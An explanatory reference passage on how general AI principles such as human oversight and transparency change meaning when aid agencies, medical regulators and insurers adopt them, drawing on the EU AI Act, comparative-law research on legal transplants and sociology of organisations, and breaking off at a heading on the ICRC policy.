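# How general AI principles change meaning in specialized institutions

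## General AI principles and the institutions that adopt them

General AI principles are broad norms, such as transparency, fairness, accountability and human oversight, that governments and international bodies have written for all uses of artificial intelligence. They usually specify no procedure or penalty. Specialized institutions, such as aid agencies, medical regulators, hospitals, insurers and armed forces, have their own missions, professional duties, vocabulary and means of enforcement. When they adopt a general principle, they restate it in those terms. The principle usually keeps its name, but the duty it describes may become broader, narrower or different in kind.

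Human oversight requires that a person can understand, check, override or stop an AI system, but the duties that follow from it can differ widely between institutions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that in aid work, people must stay in control of decisions that affect others' lives, rights and dignity. In *Trying to square the circle*, ICRC policy adviser Devidal (2024) writes that this requires qualified staff to review the tools throughout their life, a way for people to complain and obtain a remedy, and another route to help for anyone who cannot or does not want to rely on AI.

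For a radiologist in the European Union who reads scans with high-risk AI software, human oversight will mainly be a feature of the software's design. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies to such products from August 2028, the maker must design the system so that its user can understand its limits, stay alert to over-relying on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For an insurer that refuses a claim, the nearest general wording comes from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, which says people should have access to the reasons for a decision affecting their rights and be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct it. UNESCO lists this under transparency, but in a claims office it is the human check that matters most. It happens only after the refusal and only if the customer objects, whereas the radiologist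 can overrule the software before making a diagnosis.

### The principles and the harms behind them

Most of the vocabulary comes from two intergovernmental texts. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD has 38 mostly wealthy member countries, but non-members can also adopt the Recommendation, and by May 2024 it had 47 adherents, including the European Union (OECD, 2024). UNESCO's 193 member states adopted their own Recommendation in November 2021. The OECD text has five principles and the UNESCO text has ten, with considerable overlap.

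| Principle | What the texts ask for | Harm in view |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being and sustainability | Spread the benefits of AI, reduce inequalities, protect the environment | Exclusion, widening inequality, environmental damage |
| Fairness, human rights and privacy | Respect equality, dignity, autonomy and data protection; UNESCO adds an effective remedy against biased decisions | Discrimination, intrusion, loss of control over one's own life |
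| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when they are dealing with AI and, where feasible, what led to an output | Decisions that people do not know about or cannot challenge |
| Robustness, security and safety | Make systems work properly under normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions | Malfunction, attack, a system that nobody can stop |
| Accountability | Keep data, processes and decisions traceable, and manage risk throughout a system's life | Injury for which nobody answers |
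| Human oversight | Keep people able to intervene, and responsibility with people or legal entities | Misuse, runaway errors, responsibility lost in the machine |
| Proportionality (UNESCO) | Justify the choice to use AI at all, and the choice of method | Needless or excessive use, including mass surveillance |

The OECD text lists human oversight under human rights, as a safeguard that also covers misuse. Since the 2024 revision, its safety principle has also included the ability to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. UNESCO gives human oversight its own heading and is mainly concerned with attribution, requiring that it always be possible to trace responsibility to a physical person or an existing legal entity. UNESCO also includes public oversight, in addition to oversight by individuals, and holds that as a rule people should not cede life-and-death decisions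 to AI. The protective purpose of human oversight, meaning the harm it exists to prevent and the people it exists to protect, therefore already varies between the general texts before any hospital or aid agency adopts the principle. An institution can interpret "human oversight" as the ability to stop a system or as having a person responsible for it, and either interpretation is faithful to a general text.

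Proportionality can lead to a decision not to use AI. The OECD principles have no direct counterpart. They concern how to build and run trustworthy systems, whose adoption the OECD openly hopes to encourage.

### Why the wording stayed broad

The OECD's principles are general partly because they address everyone with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, in any sector. The OECD also wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time". The principles on human rights, transparency and accountability therefore qualify what AI actors should do with the recurring phrases "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of the art". The approach has worked on its own terms. After generative AI arrived, the OECD rewrote its definition of an AI system in 2023 and amended the principles in 2024, but it kept the same five principles.

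*From Principles to Process* (Yilma, 2025) describes a trade-off between durability and specificity. General principles can stay relevant as technology changes, but they offer little beyond high-level guidance. Principles for a single domain, such as health care or policing, can give more concrete direction but risk becoming outdated.

Politics also shaped UNESCO's AI principles. UNESCO's members included governments known to use AI to watch minorities and dissidents, according to Global Issues' *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), and UNESCO officials acknowledged "difficult conversations" before reaching agreement. The final text still opposes mass surveillance and social scoring, but with the word "should" rather than "must". When two principles conflict, as transparency and privacy can, UNESCO leaves the decision to a "contextual assessment" of each situation.

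Neither the OECD's recommendation nor UNESCO's is binding. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to carry out. *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in the OECD's online catalogue of AI policies, describes UNESCO's text as working through "voluntary implementation". States can sign such a document without first deciding what fairness would require of a particular welfare office.

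Someone has to decide what a general principle means in a specialized field, and in some fields nobody did for some time. Sandvik and Jumbert (2023), in *AI in Aid*, found that no major donor country yet engaged extensively with AI in its humanitarian policy, four years after the OECD principles and nearly two after UNESCO's. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, observed that ethical debate held close to an organization can change what the organization does but has to be narrow and pragmatic, while debate at a distance is free to make radical demands but hardly ever has an effect. A specialized institution that restates a general principle is, knowingly or not, giving up some of that freedom for a better chance of changing practice.

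### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) made the fullest early case against relying on principles. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published AI principles or similar statements, and a review had found many of them converging on something close to the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. In medicine, doctors and ethics committees specify these principles and balance them against one another in each case, an approach medical ethicists call principlism. Mittelstadt argued that AI ethics had borrowed this approach but lacked four features of medicine that make it work.

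Medicine has a common aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and companies owe their main duties to shareholders, so public and private interests compete. Hospitals and drug companies also need money, but Mittelstadt argued that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients for it, and that nothing of similar scope restrained AI companies.

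AI development also lacks professional norms. Medicine has worked out over centuries what a good doctor does, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report followed the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. AI developers come from many disciplines, share no such history, and may never see the people their systems harm.

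Medicine also has proven methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics review committees, accreditation and licensing. Clinicians rarely consult high-level principles directly, and instead work from institutional policies and precedents that incorporate them. For AI, someone would have to derive mid-level norms from a principle and then concrete requirements from those norms, making a value judgement at each stage. Mittelstadt concluded that wide agreement on a principle does not justify the requirements an institution derives from it, so each step must be defended separately. "Fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts. Reasonable people hold conflicting views about them, and the conflict becomes apparent only when someone has to apply them.

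The last gap is accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose the licence to practise, whereas professional bodies in computing could do little more than expel a member, who could then carry on working. Mittelstadt's best evidence concerns this gap. He cites a study in which the code of ethics of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, had little effect on software engineers' everyday decisions. He also cites a meta-analysis of codes across professions, which found that simply having a code had no discernible effect. Codes had an effect only where organisations had embedded them in their culture and actively enforced them.

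All of this concerns the people who build AI and applies less directly to the institutions that buy it. A hospital that adopts human oversight can attach it to existing fiduciary duties, professional norms, review committees and malpractice law. An aid agency has a strong common aim, but Devidal concedes that humanitarian organisations already fall short in accountability to the people they serve. An insurer answers to regulators and courts, but its interest in a disputed claim conflicts with the claimant's. Mittelstadt predicted that conflicting practical requirements would "almost certainly emerge" across sectors, and these unequal starting points are one good reason to expect them.

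### Which gaps have narrowed since 2019

Accountability has changed the most, though so far largely on paper. The European Union issued non-binding ethics guidelines in 2019 and followed them with the AI Act, a binding law that came into force in August 2024. Yilma describes such principles as a temporary way station to regulation. Article 14 of the Act legally requires makers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight. Article 26 requires organisations that use those systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (*Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, a copy of the provision from the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

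The Article 14 duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. It requires makers to enable users to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that this focus on makers does not adequately deal with design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. For example, a radiologist with a long queue of scans may be aware of automation bias but have no time to question the machine's output.

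There has been some progress on methods. UNESCO has built tools for applying its Recommendation, including a readiness assessment that helps a government find out how prepared it is. The UN Development Programme's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) is a national example. But a hospital or an aid agency faces a very different question, which is whether a particular system is acceptable. UNESCO's Recommendation also provides for ethical impact assessments of AI systems, which come closer to addressing that question.

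Professional norms have developed mainly among the users of AI. The ICRC adopted its AI policy in 2024, and the World Health Organization has issued principles for AI in health. These documents guide aid workers and clinicians, but they do not make AI development a profession, and developers still seem to lack common aims and fiduciary duties. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act require makers to build products that people can oversee and users to staff them properly, but neither article requires developers to put patients first.

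Yilma, writing six years after Mittelstadt, still found AI principles "in a state of flux" and drew a warning from internet bills of rights. These were declarations, mostly from civil society groups, that proposed rights for the online world. They multiplied after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the United States and its allies in 2013, then mostly faded from view, with exceptions such as Brazil's internet law of 2014. Yilma concluded that norm-making has to outlast the scandal that prompted it, be legitimate both in its content and in who takes part, and have an institution to carry it forward. It also benefits from novelty, by which Yilma meant breaking general rights into specific ones and stating who has which duties. For instance, some internet bills of rights split privacy into a right to use encryption and a freedom from surveillance, and assigned duties to technology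 companies as well as states.

Yilma's complaint that AI principles seldom draw on human rights law may hold for company codes, but UNESCO's text invokes that law throughout. The point about institutions is stronger. Yilma would like bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD to lead a global process for clarifying the principles. Medical regulators and aid agencies already have their own processes, so they can define terms and assign duties without waiting for a global one. But each field will then define the terms for itself, leading to the fragmentation that worries Yilma.

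### How to judge an adaptation

Because these fields are so different, this reference compares them using the same six questions, listed below. The questions are its own, not an established legal or scientific test. The answer from the OECD principles appears beside each question as a baseline for the specialized versions.

- Whom does the rule protect, and from what? Everybody, from a long list of harms.
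- Who now bears the duty? All AI actors, according to their roles.
- What counts as compliance? Measures that suit the context and the state of the art, with no test for either.
- Who checks? An OECD committee reports on how the Recommendation is being put into practice, within five years of its revision and at least every ten years after that. Nobody inspects individual systems.
- What follows a breach? No legal penalty.
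- Who can contest the result? People whom an output harms should receive enough information to challenge it, but the OECD names no place to take the challenge.

Where enforcement is strong, it is easy to overlook whether the injured person has a way to object. A regulator can fine a company heavily under a rule that provides none, and whether that person is better protected then depends on how well the regulator does its job.

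The answers point to one of three outcomes. Reinterpretation means the principle keeps its name but requires something different, whether better or worse. Human oversight, for example, becomes an override control for a radiologist and an appeal to a member of staff for an insurance customer. Hollowing out means an institution formally adopts the principle but it no longer constrains anyone, as when a reviewer signs off every output without the time or authority to reverse one. Strengthening means the principle gains a duty, a test, a remedy or an enforcer that the general version lacked. Article 14, for example, requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it.

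The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. An asylum seeker may therefore go without a protection that others have under the same article.

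## What comparative law has found about borrowed rules

Comparative lawyers have studied for decades what happens when governments copy one another's laws. They call a rule taken from another legal system a legal transplant. Most of their evidence comes from contracts, company law and constitutions. This evidence is relevant to AI principles because a hospital or aid agency that restates "transparency" is also borrowing words that others wrote for other purposes, and its staff will read those words in light of their own training.

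### Watson and Legrand on whether rules can travel

In *Legal Transplants* (1993, first published in 1974), the legal historian Alan Watson argued that societies mostly borrow their laws rather than develop them out of their own circumstances. *Constitutional transfer* (Frankenberg, 2010) recounts some of the evidence. Rules on the property of married couples passed from the Visigoths to Spain and from Spain to California. Rules about an ox that gores someone are so alike in the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi and the Book of Exodus that Watson inferred a common source. He called the transplanting of rules "socially easy" and explained that lawyers have to argue from authority, so they prefer an existing rule to a new one.

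Pierre Legrand, in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997), replied that legal transplants never happen. He argued that a rule consists of its words and their meaning, and that most of the meaning comes from the people who apply it. Those people bring assumptions they absorbed from their education and language, often without noticing. Legrand even described every English child as a common lawyer in the making, years before the child thinks of law school. When a second country enacts the same sentence, its lawyers give the words their own meaning, so only the words have moved. Legrand added that a rule can usually be read in several ways, and that power decides which reading prevails more than insight does.

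Watson replied that he had long accepted that a rule changes when another country adopts it. Judges in two countries may interpret an identical statute differently because their traditions differ. His claim was that rules, concepts and legal structures can be borrowed, and that nobody can understand legal history without seeing how often this happens. Frankenberg found this reply evasive because it left out Legrand's proposal to study context instead of bare text. But he also thought Legrand overstated the case by letting local context settle the whole meaning of a rule. Mousourakis (2013), in *Legal Transplants and Legal Development*, takes a similar middle position, arguing that law depends on its surroundings but that calling transplants impossible exaggerates cultural difference and conflicts with history.

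By the end, the two men disagreed more about the word "transplant" than about the facts. Both accepted that a rule's text moves between legal systems and that its meaning changes. Neither asked whether the people a protective rule was written for are still protected after the change, which is the most important question for such a rule.

Napoleon's armies imposed the French civil code of 1804 on much of Europe, yet many countries kept it or enacted modified versions after his defeat. Graziadei (2006), in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*, attributes this partly to a shared legal heritage and partly to the code's rather loose wording, which made it easy to adapt. Countries also left out articles they disliked, such as those on marriage and divorce. One article dealt with damage caused by things in a person's custody. French courts eventually built a broad system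 of strict liability on it, so that an injured person did not have to prove fault. Italy and the Netherlands had also adopted the code but did not extend the article in this way. Courts outside France often read the code more literally than French courts did, which in this case gave injured people less protection.

### Political obstacles and missing parts

Otto Kahn-Freund, a German-British labour lawyer, also wrote about transplants in 1974 and was more cautious than Watson. He placed legal institutions on a range from those that transfer mechanically, like a new carburettor fitted to an engine, to those that transfer organically, like an organ the new body may reject. He thought that geography and custom had lost much of their force as obstacles and that politics, meaning the way a country distributes power, now mattered most. As a warning, he cited Britain's import of American rules on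 collective labour relations, which he called a misuse of comparative law.

The legal sociologist Gunther Teubner, in *Legal Irritants* (1998), kept Kahn-Freund's range but considered the emphasis on politics a product of the Cold War. Some rules are closely tied to the economy, and others to technology, health or science. Changing the law does not by itself change how a market or a profession works, so a borrowed rule with such close ties meets resistance that no legislature can remove by redrafting the rule.

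Frankenberg was more interested in how a rule becomes portable in the first place. He studied constitutions, and compared the worldwide stock of constitutional ideas to an IKEA store. The process has four steps:

1. A norm appears to start somewhere, though the origin is often doubtful. Belgium's constitution of 1831 was a model for several others, yet only about 15 percent of it was original.
2. Lawyers and commentators take the norm out of its context. They drop the disputes that surrounded it and the record of how it has worked, and present an idealised version. Germany's constitutional complaint, which lets individuals take alleged violations of their basic rights to the constitutional court, became a popular export as an effective remedy. Few importers noticed that fewer than 2 percent of complaints succeed.
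3. The idealised norm joins a common stock from which anyone can choose.
4. The importer reassembles it in a new setting, without the original plan and with unreliable instructions.

A borrowed norm may not fit its new setting, or it may come without the institutions, doctrines and working habits that made it effective at home. Mittelstadt complains, for example, that AI ethics took over the principles of medicine without its review committees, licensing and malpractice law.

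The OECD and UNESCO recommendations look much like the stock in Frankenberg's third step. They offer standard items, already detached from any one setting, that a hospital or an aid agency has to assemble. Frankenberg also noticed that such a stock leaves out clauses tied to a particular setting, such as the abolition of untouchability in India's constitution, which makes no sense outside the caste systems of India and some of its neighbours. Such clauses tend to record a particular injustice or an unresolved conflict. A general list of AI principles is likely to omit harms peculiar to one field for the same reason, and an institution that only implements the list will omit them too.

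### Good faith in English contract law

Teubner's main example is a 1993 European Union directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, which the United Kingdom implemented through regulations in 1994. Under the directive, a term is unfair if, contrary to the requirement of good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. English law had no general duty of good faith between contracting parties. The country's highest court rejected such a duty in negotiations in *Walford v Miles* (1992), calling it "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties" and unworkable in practice.

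Germany, by contrast, had an elaborate law of good faith. Its civil code of 1900 contained a short clause on the subject, which judges and professors developed into a system through the upheavals of the twentieth century. They used it to add duties to contracts, such as duties to inform and to cooperate, and to stop people from abusing their contractual rights. They even used it to rewrite contracts when events had destroyed the bargain.

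These duties suited the German economy. Banks and owners financed companies for the long term, firms kept the same suppliers for years, and employees had considerable independence. Such arrangements depend on trust and are easy to exploit, and the courts used good faith to limit the exploitation. Business associations also wrote many standard contracts, and consumer groups and other interests had some say in the standards the courts could draw on.

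Teubner expected the words "good faith" to cause two separate disturbances when they entered English law, the first among lawyers. English judges usually reason from the facts of cases rather than deriving results from an abstract principle through a series of defined concepts. Teubner predicted that they would work out what good faith means for common relationships, such as landlord and tenant or doctor and patient, and that the resulting doctrine would be looser and more situational than the German one.

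The second disturbance would be in the economy. British companies relied on shorter-term finance than German ones, competed more and cooperated less, and gave managers more control over staff. Business associations were weak. If judges had imposed German duties of cooperation, firms would have met them with "cool indifference". Good faith, which mainly helped people cooperate in Germany, would mainly forbid certain excesses in Britain. It could still have a strong effect there, because judges could use it to restrain powerful companies that made arbitrary decisions about weaker parties.

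The results could differ widely for standard contracts. A German court could ask whether the bodies that negotiated the terms had properly represented consumers, but an English court usually had no negotiation to examine. In *George Mitchell v Finney Lock Seeds*, a 1983 dispute between a seed merchant and a farmer, the House of Lords treated the whole trade's long use of similar clauses as a point against a clause limiting liability. English judges and regulators would therefore have to decide for themselves whether a term was fair to the customer.

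Teubner called a borrowed rule of this kind a legal irritant, meaning that it unsettles its new setting and sets off unplanned changes. Businesses adjust to the legal change, their adjustments produce new disputes, and the disputes change the law again. The directive was supposed to make European contract law more uniform, but Teubner expected it to create new differences.

Teubner was mostly forecasting. He wrote only four years after the British regulations and offered his account of English judges as a guess, so the article is better evidence of how a principle can change than of what English courts later did. Its most useful point for AI principles is that a changed meaning can be an improvement. A ban on unfair terms might do a lot for a British consumer facing a large company's small print, while a German duty to cooperate would have done little.

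### The transplant effect in 49 countries

Case studies can show how borrowing succeeds or fails, but not how often. The best-known attempt to measure this is *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001; published in the *European Economic Review* in 2003), which examined 49 non-socialist countries. Earlier research on the same countries had concluded that a country's legal family mattered (English common law, or French, German or Scandinavian civil law). The three researchers suspected that how the law had arrived mattered more.

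They classified ten countries, including England, France, Germany and the United States, as origins that had largely developed their own formal legal order. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A receiving country counted as receptive if it met either of two conditions:

- It adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or at least made an informed choice. Japan met this condition. It studied foreign models at length, drafted codes on French lines, then chose a mainly German model and left room for local custom.
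- Its population already knew the basic principles of the law. This covered countries with a recent legal history in common, and also colonies such as Australia, where English settlers had brought English law with them.

Eleven countries qualified and 28, including Colombia, did not. Colombia copied a Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly, and dropped a requirement that the state approve new corporations without apparent thought. It introduced the requirement later in the century, just as most other countries were relaxing theirs.

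The researchers measured what they called legality, the effectiveness of legal institutions, using five survey scores from 1980 to 1995, each on a scale from zero to ten. The scores rated the efficiency of the judiciary, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, the low risk that a government would seize property, and the low risk that it would repudiate a contract. Because countries that did well on one score tended to do well on all of them, the researchers combined the five into a weighted index, which captured about 85 percent of the variation. They then used regression to estimate how the index varied with a country's legal family, its OECD membership, and the way it had received its law.

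| Characteristic | Estimated difference in the legality index |
|---|---|
| Unreceptive transplant | 3.0 points lower (70 percent of a standard deviation) |
| Receptive transplant | No detectable difference from an origin country |
| French legal family | 2.1 points lower (48 percent of a standard deviation) |
| German or Scandinavian legal family | No detectable difference from the English family |
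| OECD member | 4.3 points higher |

Berkowitz and colleagues called the first of these differences the transplant effect. Borrowed law worked worse in countries that had neither adapted it nor already been familiar with it. This effect had no direct link to national income, but it had a large indirect one, because countries with weaker legal institutions were poorer. In their model, Colombia's income per head in 1994 would have been about $3,785 instead of $1,400 if the country had adapted its borrowed law or already been familiar with it.

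The study also found, though this has had less attention, that the borrowed statutes protected shareholders and creditors about as well on paper as the originals did. Of 22 comparisons between origins and transplants, 19 showed no statistically significant difference.

The main result held up when the researchers reclassified disputed cases such as Mexico, Spain and the United States. It was somewhat stronger, at 87 percent of a standard deviation, when they used different legality scores from 1997 and 1998. The claim that the French family of law is bad for growth was less stable.

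The study is weaker evidence of cause than these figures suggest. Nobody assigned countries to adapt their laws or to copy them blindly. A state that could send experts abroad, compare several codes and redraft them, as Japan did, probably already had capable officials and lawyers, who would have improved its courts whatever law it chose. The researchers could not rule this out because they had no data on how well each country's legal order worked before the foreign law arrived. Settlers also brought much more than familiarity with English law. OECD membership overlapped heavily with the main variable, since 18 of the 21 origins and receptive transplants were members, compared with only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants. The researchers made only a "cautious" recommendation that countries borrow from others with a similar legal heritage or invest in information and training before adopting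 a law.

The familiarity test has another problem, especially for aid agencies, because a rule can suit the people who run an institution very well and still be foreign to others it governs. Australia counts as receptive because the settlers knew English law, but the Aboriginal population, from whom the settlers had seized power by force, did not.

### Borrowed rules that gained force late

Some legal transplants appear to fail for decades before they begin to work. In 1950, under American influence, Japan added a duty of loyalty to its Commercial Code, requiring company directors to put the company's interests before their own. Kanda and Milhaupt (2003) found in *Re-examining Legal Transplants* that Japanese courts did not apply it as a separate duty for almost forty years. The code already contained a duty of care, and in 1970 the Supreme Court treated the new duty as merely spelling out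 the old one. The duty of loyalty began to matter more in the late 1980s. Shareholder lawsuits became much more common after 1993, when Japan cut the court fee for such suits to a small fixed sum.

Kanda and Milhaupt attributed the delay to motivation and fit. The people who brought the rule to Japan were not responding to strong local demand. The rule also had to fit both the surrounding law and the wider economy, where banks and long-term business partners did much of the monitoring of managers. When those arrangements weakened, there was more need for the rule.

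Japan was a model of receptiveness in the study by Berkowitz and colleagues, yet this rule went unused there for decades. Receptiveness evidently varies from rule to rule, so an institution that applies one principle well may leave another unused.

Other research on Japan also gives reason not to judge borrowed rules too early. West (2001), in *The Puzzling Divergence of Corporate Law*, compared the development of Japan's code with that of the American Model Business Corporation Act. Both descend from an Illinois statute of 1933, but they drifted apart. West's explanation was that Japan changed its law mainly in response to outside shocks. McGinty (2022), in *Long Legal Transplants*, describes twenty years of reform to Japan's rules on directors' pay as a single, very slow transplant.

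Thailand imported corporate criminal liability, which allows a court to convict a company as well as the individuals who run it. Schuldt (2023) credits the Supreme Court with driving its development. The written rule alone had achieved little in either country. In both, judges had the authority to give existing wording new legal effect, and someone outside the company, a shareholder or a prosecutor, could bring a case before them.

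### Where the comparison with AI principles fails

Neither the OECD nor the UNESCO text is binding, and most of the organisations that adopt their principles are not states, which weakens the comparison with legal transplants.

Courts usually interpret the rules a country imports, but an aid agency that adopts an AI policy often writes the policy, interprets it and decides whether it has complied. If the policy becomes inconvenient, the agency can rewrite it or stop mentioning it. The late strengthening seen in Japan is much less likely where no outsider can bring a case. Norms do spread among organisations without courts, as the humanitarian principles did from the Red Cross to other aid bodies, but their force depends on donors, staff and reputation.

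Institutions adopting general AI principles also have less experience to draw on than legislators borrowing foreign rules. Mousourakis advises a legislator considering a foreign rule to ask first whether it has solved the problem in its country of origin, and then whether it would do so in the new one. An institution can't ask the first question of a general AI principle in the usual way, because the principle has no country of origin where it has been applied for decades. The closest substitute is the principle's record in another institution, but most institutions started applying such principles at about the same time.

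An organisation does not gain the authority of a court by imitating one. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, describes how private companies that make rules for online speech have adopted the forms of law, including quasi-legal language, trained professional decision-makers and appeals. The most developed example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove or keep content on the company's platforms and publishes reasoned opinions. Abiri accepts that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they do not justify the company holding that power in the first place. He proposes that bodies the public already regards as authoritative should set the important rules, that the reasons should take a form people recognise, and that anyone affected should have access to an impartial review and a real remedy.

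Abiri's subject is legitimacy, which he defines as people's belief that power is exercised rightfully. Patients may trust a system that harms them or distrust one that helps, so legitimacy in this sense does not guarantee protection. His third condition, that the reviewer be independent of the people who made the decision and able to change it, is still a practical test for any internal appeal.

The comparison holds up better in health care, because medical device law is binding in the European Union and the United States, and regulators can keep a product off the market. When a general principle enters such a system, inspectors check compliance with it and courts eventually rule on it. The humanitarian cases depend much more on what organisations do when nobody can compel them, and sociology is a better guide to that than comparative law.

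### How organisations absorb outside rules

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that schools, hospitals and companies adopt the offices, plans and procedures that outsiders expect of a modern organisation because doing so brings them support and resources. These procedures often get in the way of daily work, so organisations keep the two separate. Sociologists call this gap between official policy and actual work decoupling. Managers maintain it by avoiding close inspection, keeping goals vague, and counting what is easy to count. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals record that they have treated patients, which is easier to show than that they have cured them.

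An AI ethics board could likewise reassure donors or customers even if it has never stopped a project. But decoupling need not involve bad faith, because staff may believe in the policy and have no time to follow it.

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman found that organisations can also change the law they are supposed to obey. The civil rights laws of the 1960s prohibited discrimination at work but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (Edelman, 1992) showed how employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which personnel managers told one another would help in court. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly treated such structures as a sign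 that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether they worked. Judges were most likely to do this when the person suing had little power.

This evidence comes from one country and one field of law, and covers only disputes that reached a federal judge. But most AI principles, like the law Edelman described, set a broad duty with no clear test of compliance. A regulator deciding what "appropriate" oversight means may well look at what companies already do.

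In *Human Rights and Gender Violence* (2006), the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry followed United Nations officials and local activists who were trying to apply international standards on violence against women in several countries, including India, Fiji and China. The work depended on intermediaries who understood both the international language of rights and the local way of talking about families and injury. They had to present the standards in familiar terms or nobody would adopt them, but standards that were made too familiar no longer served their purpose of challenging the people who held power.

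Merry's finding complicates the advice from Berkowitz and colleagues. People are more willing to use a rule that fits well, but Teubner's good faith clause stood to help British consumers most where it fitted British business worst. A principle that an institution adopts without disruption may be well adapted, or it may require only what staff were already doing. The text of the policy will rarely show which, so we have to look in each case at who gained a duty and whose decisions changed.

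### Predictions for the cases

The theories suggest seven predictions for AI principles in specialised institutions. None follows strictly from research on national law, and the cases could contradict any of them.

- **Existing concepts will shape the meaning.** An institution will read a general principle as a version of something its professionals already do. Legrand and Teubner would both expect this. An institution that created a wholly new duty would be an exception.
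- **Adapted principles will work better than copied ones.** This is the transplant effect applied to organisations. It would fail if carefully tailored policies were ignored as often as copied ones.
- **Protection will be lost where supporting parts are missing.** If the original idea relied on a complaints body, trained reviewers or access to records, and the institution adopts only the wording, the people affected should be worse protected than the wording suggests.
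- **Resistance will be strongest where a principle costs power or money.** Kahn-Freund would look for threats to those in control, and Teubner for conflicts with the way the sector earns its living. Principles that cost little should spread quickly and change little.
- **Strong principles will have side effects.** A duty that really constrains people will lead them to adjust elsewhere, for instance in staffing, purchasing or the way they describe a product. Some of the adjustments will undermine the duty.
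- **Paperwork will replace results where nobody inspects the work.** Meyer and Rowan would expect policies and committees with little effect on daily decisions. Edelman would add that regulators may come to accept them as compliance.
- **Weak principles will gain force only if an outsider can invoke them.** Japan's duty of loyalty needed shareholders who could sue and judges who could rule against directors. An AI principle with no such outsider should stay as weak as it was on the day of its adoption, or get weaker.

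## How the Red Cross tied AI principles to humanitarian ones

The four humanitarian principles (humanity, impartiality, neutrality and independence) started in the Red Cross. Over decades, they spread to other charities and the United Nations, which altered them. In 2024, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used the same four principles to restate general AI principles for its own staff.

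### What the four principles require in a conflict

- **Humanity** means relieving suffering wherever it occurs and respecting the dignity of the people who suffer.
- **Impartiality** means giving aid by need alone, with the most urgent cases first. A clinic treats a badly wounded soldier before a lightly wounded one, whichever army either of them fought for.
- **Neutrality** means taking no side in the fighting and staying out of political, racial, religious and ideological controversies.
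- **Independence** means that governments, donors and armed groups do not make the agency's decisions. An army that escorts a food convoy does not get to choose the villages.

Humanity and impartiality describe what aid workers owe to people in need, while neutrality and independence mostly help aid workers reach them. An armed group that believes an agency works for its enemy may close roads to the agency or shoot at its trucks, and civilians may stop talking to its staff. The people who then go without help usually had no part in the decision that damaged the agency's reputation.

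Impartiality resembles fairness in the general AI principles, but the two can conflict. A model that approves the same share of applicants from two villages would pass one common statistical test of fairness, but it would breach impartiality if one village had lost its harvest and needed far more help. Neutrality has no real counterpart in the OECD and UNESCO principles, neither of which includes a recommendation to consider which side of a war a software company supports.

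### How the principles changed as they spread

The legal scholar Sharpe (2023), in *It's all relative*, traced the four principles to the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which consists of the ICRC, the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies and their international federation. The first four of the Movement's seven Fundamental Principles became common across the aid sector, while voluntary service, unity and universality mostly remained specific to the Movement.

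A 1994 Code of Conduct for disaster relief extended versions of the four principles to non-governmental organisations (NGOs). It forbids using aid to promote a political or religious standpoint but affirms an organisation's right to hold and voice such opinions, which Red Cross neutrality would rule out. Oxfam's own principles include only impartiality and independence. Médecins Sans Frontières considered giving up neutrality but decided to keep it.

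The United Nations left out a different principle, independence. General Assembly Resolution 46/182, which created the UN's present humanitarian system in 1991, requires humanity, neutrality and impartiality. Sharpe explains that an organisation made up of states and responsive to them had no role for independence, and the UN system used fewer than four principles until 2003. Kahn-Freund's warning about politics fits this case well, since the missing principle would have limited the member states' power.

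Sharpe concludes that the principles have no single fixed meaning and legally cannot have one. Aid organisations share an understanding of them, but what each principle requires, and whether it is binding, depends on where the organisation got it. A Red Cross society takes the principles from the Movement's own rules, a UN agency from General Assembly resolutions, and a charity from whatever code it has signed. Sharpe also rejects the common claim that international law makes all four principles binding on everyone who delivers aid.

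These differences do not always leave people worse off. A charity that publicly condemns a massacre may protect civilians by drawing attention to it, while an organisation that keeps quiet may protect prisoners because it can keep visiting them. But an agency that promises "neutral" AI has to say whose version of neutrality it means.

### Drafting the ICRC policy

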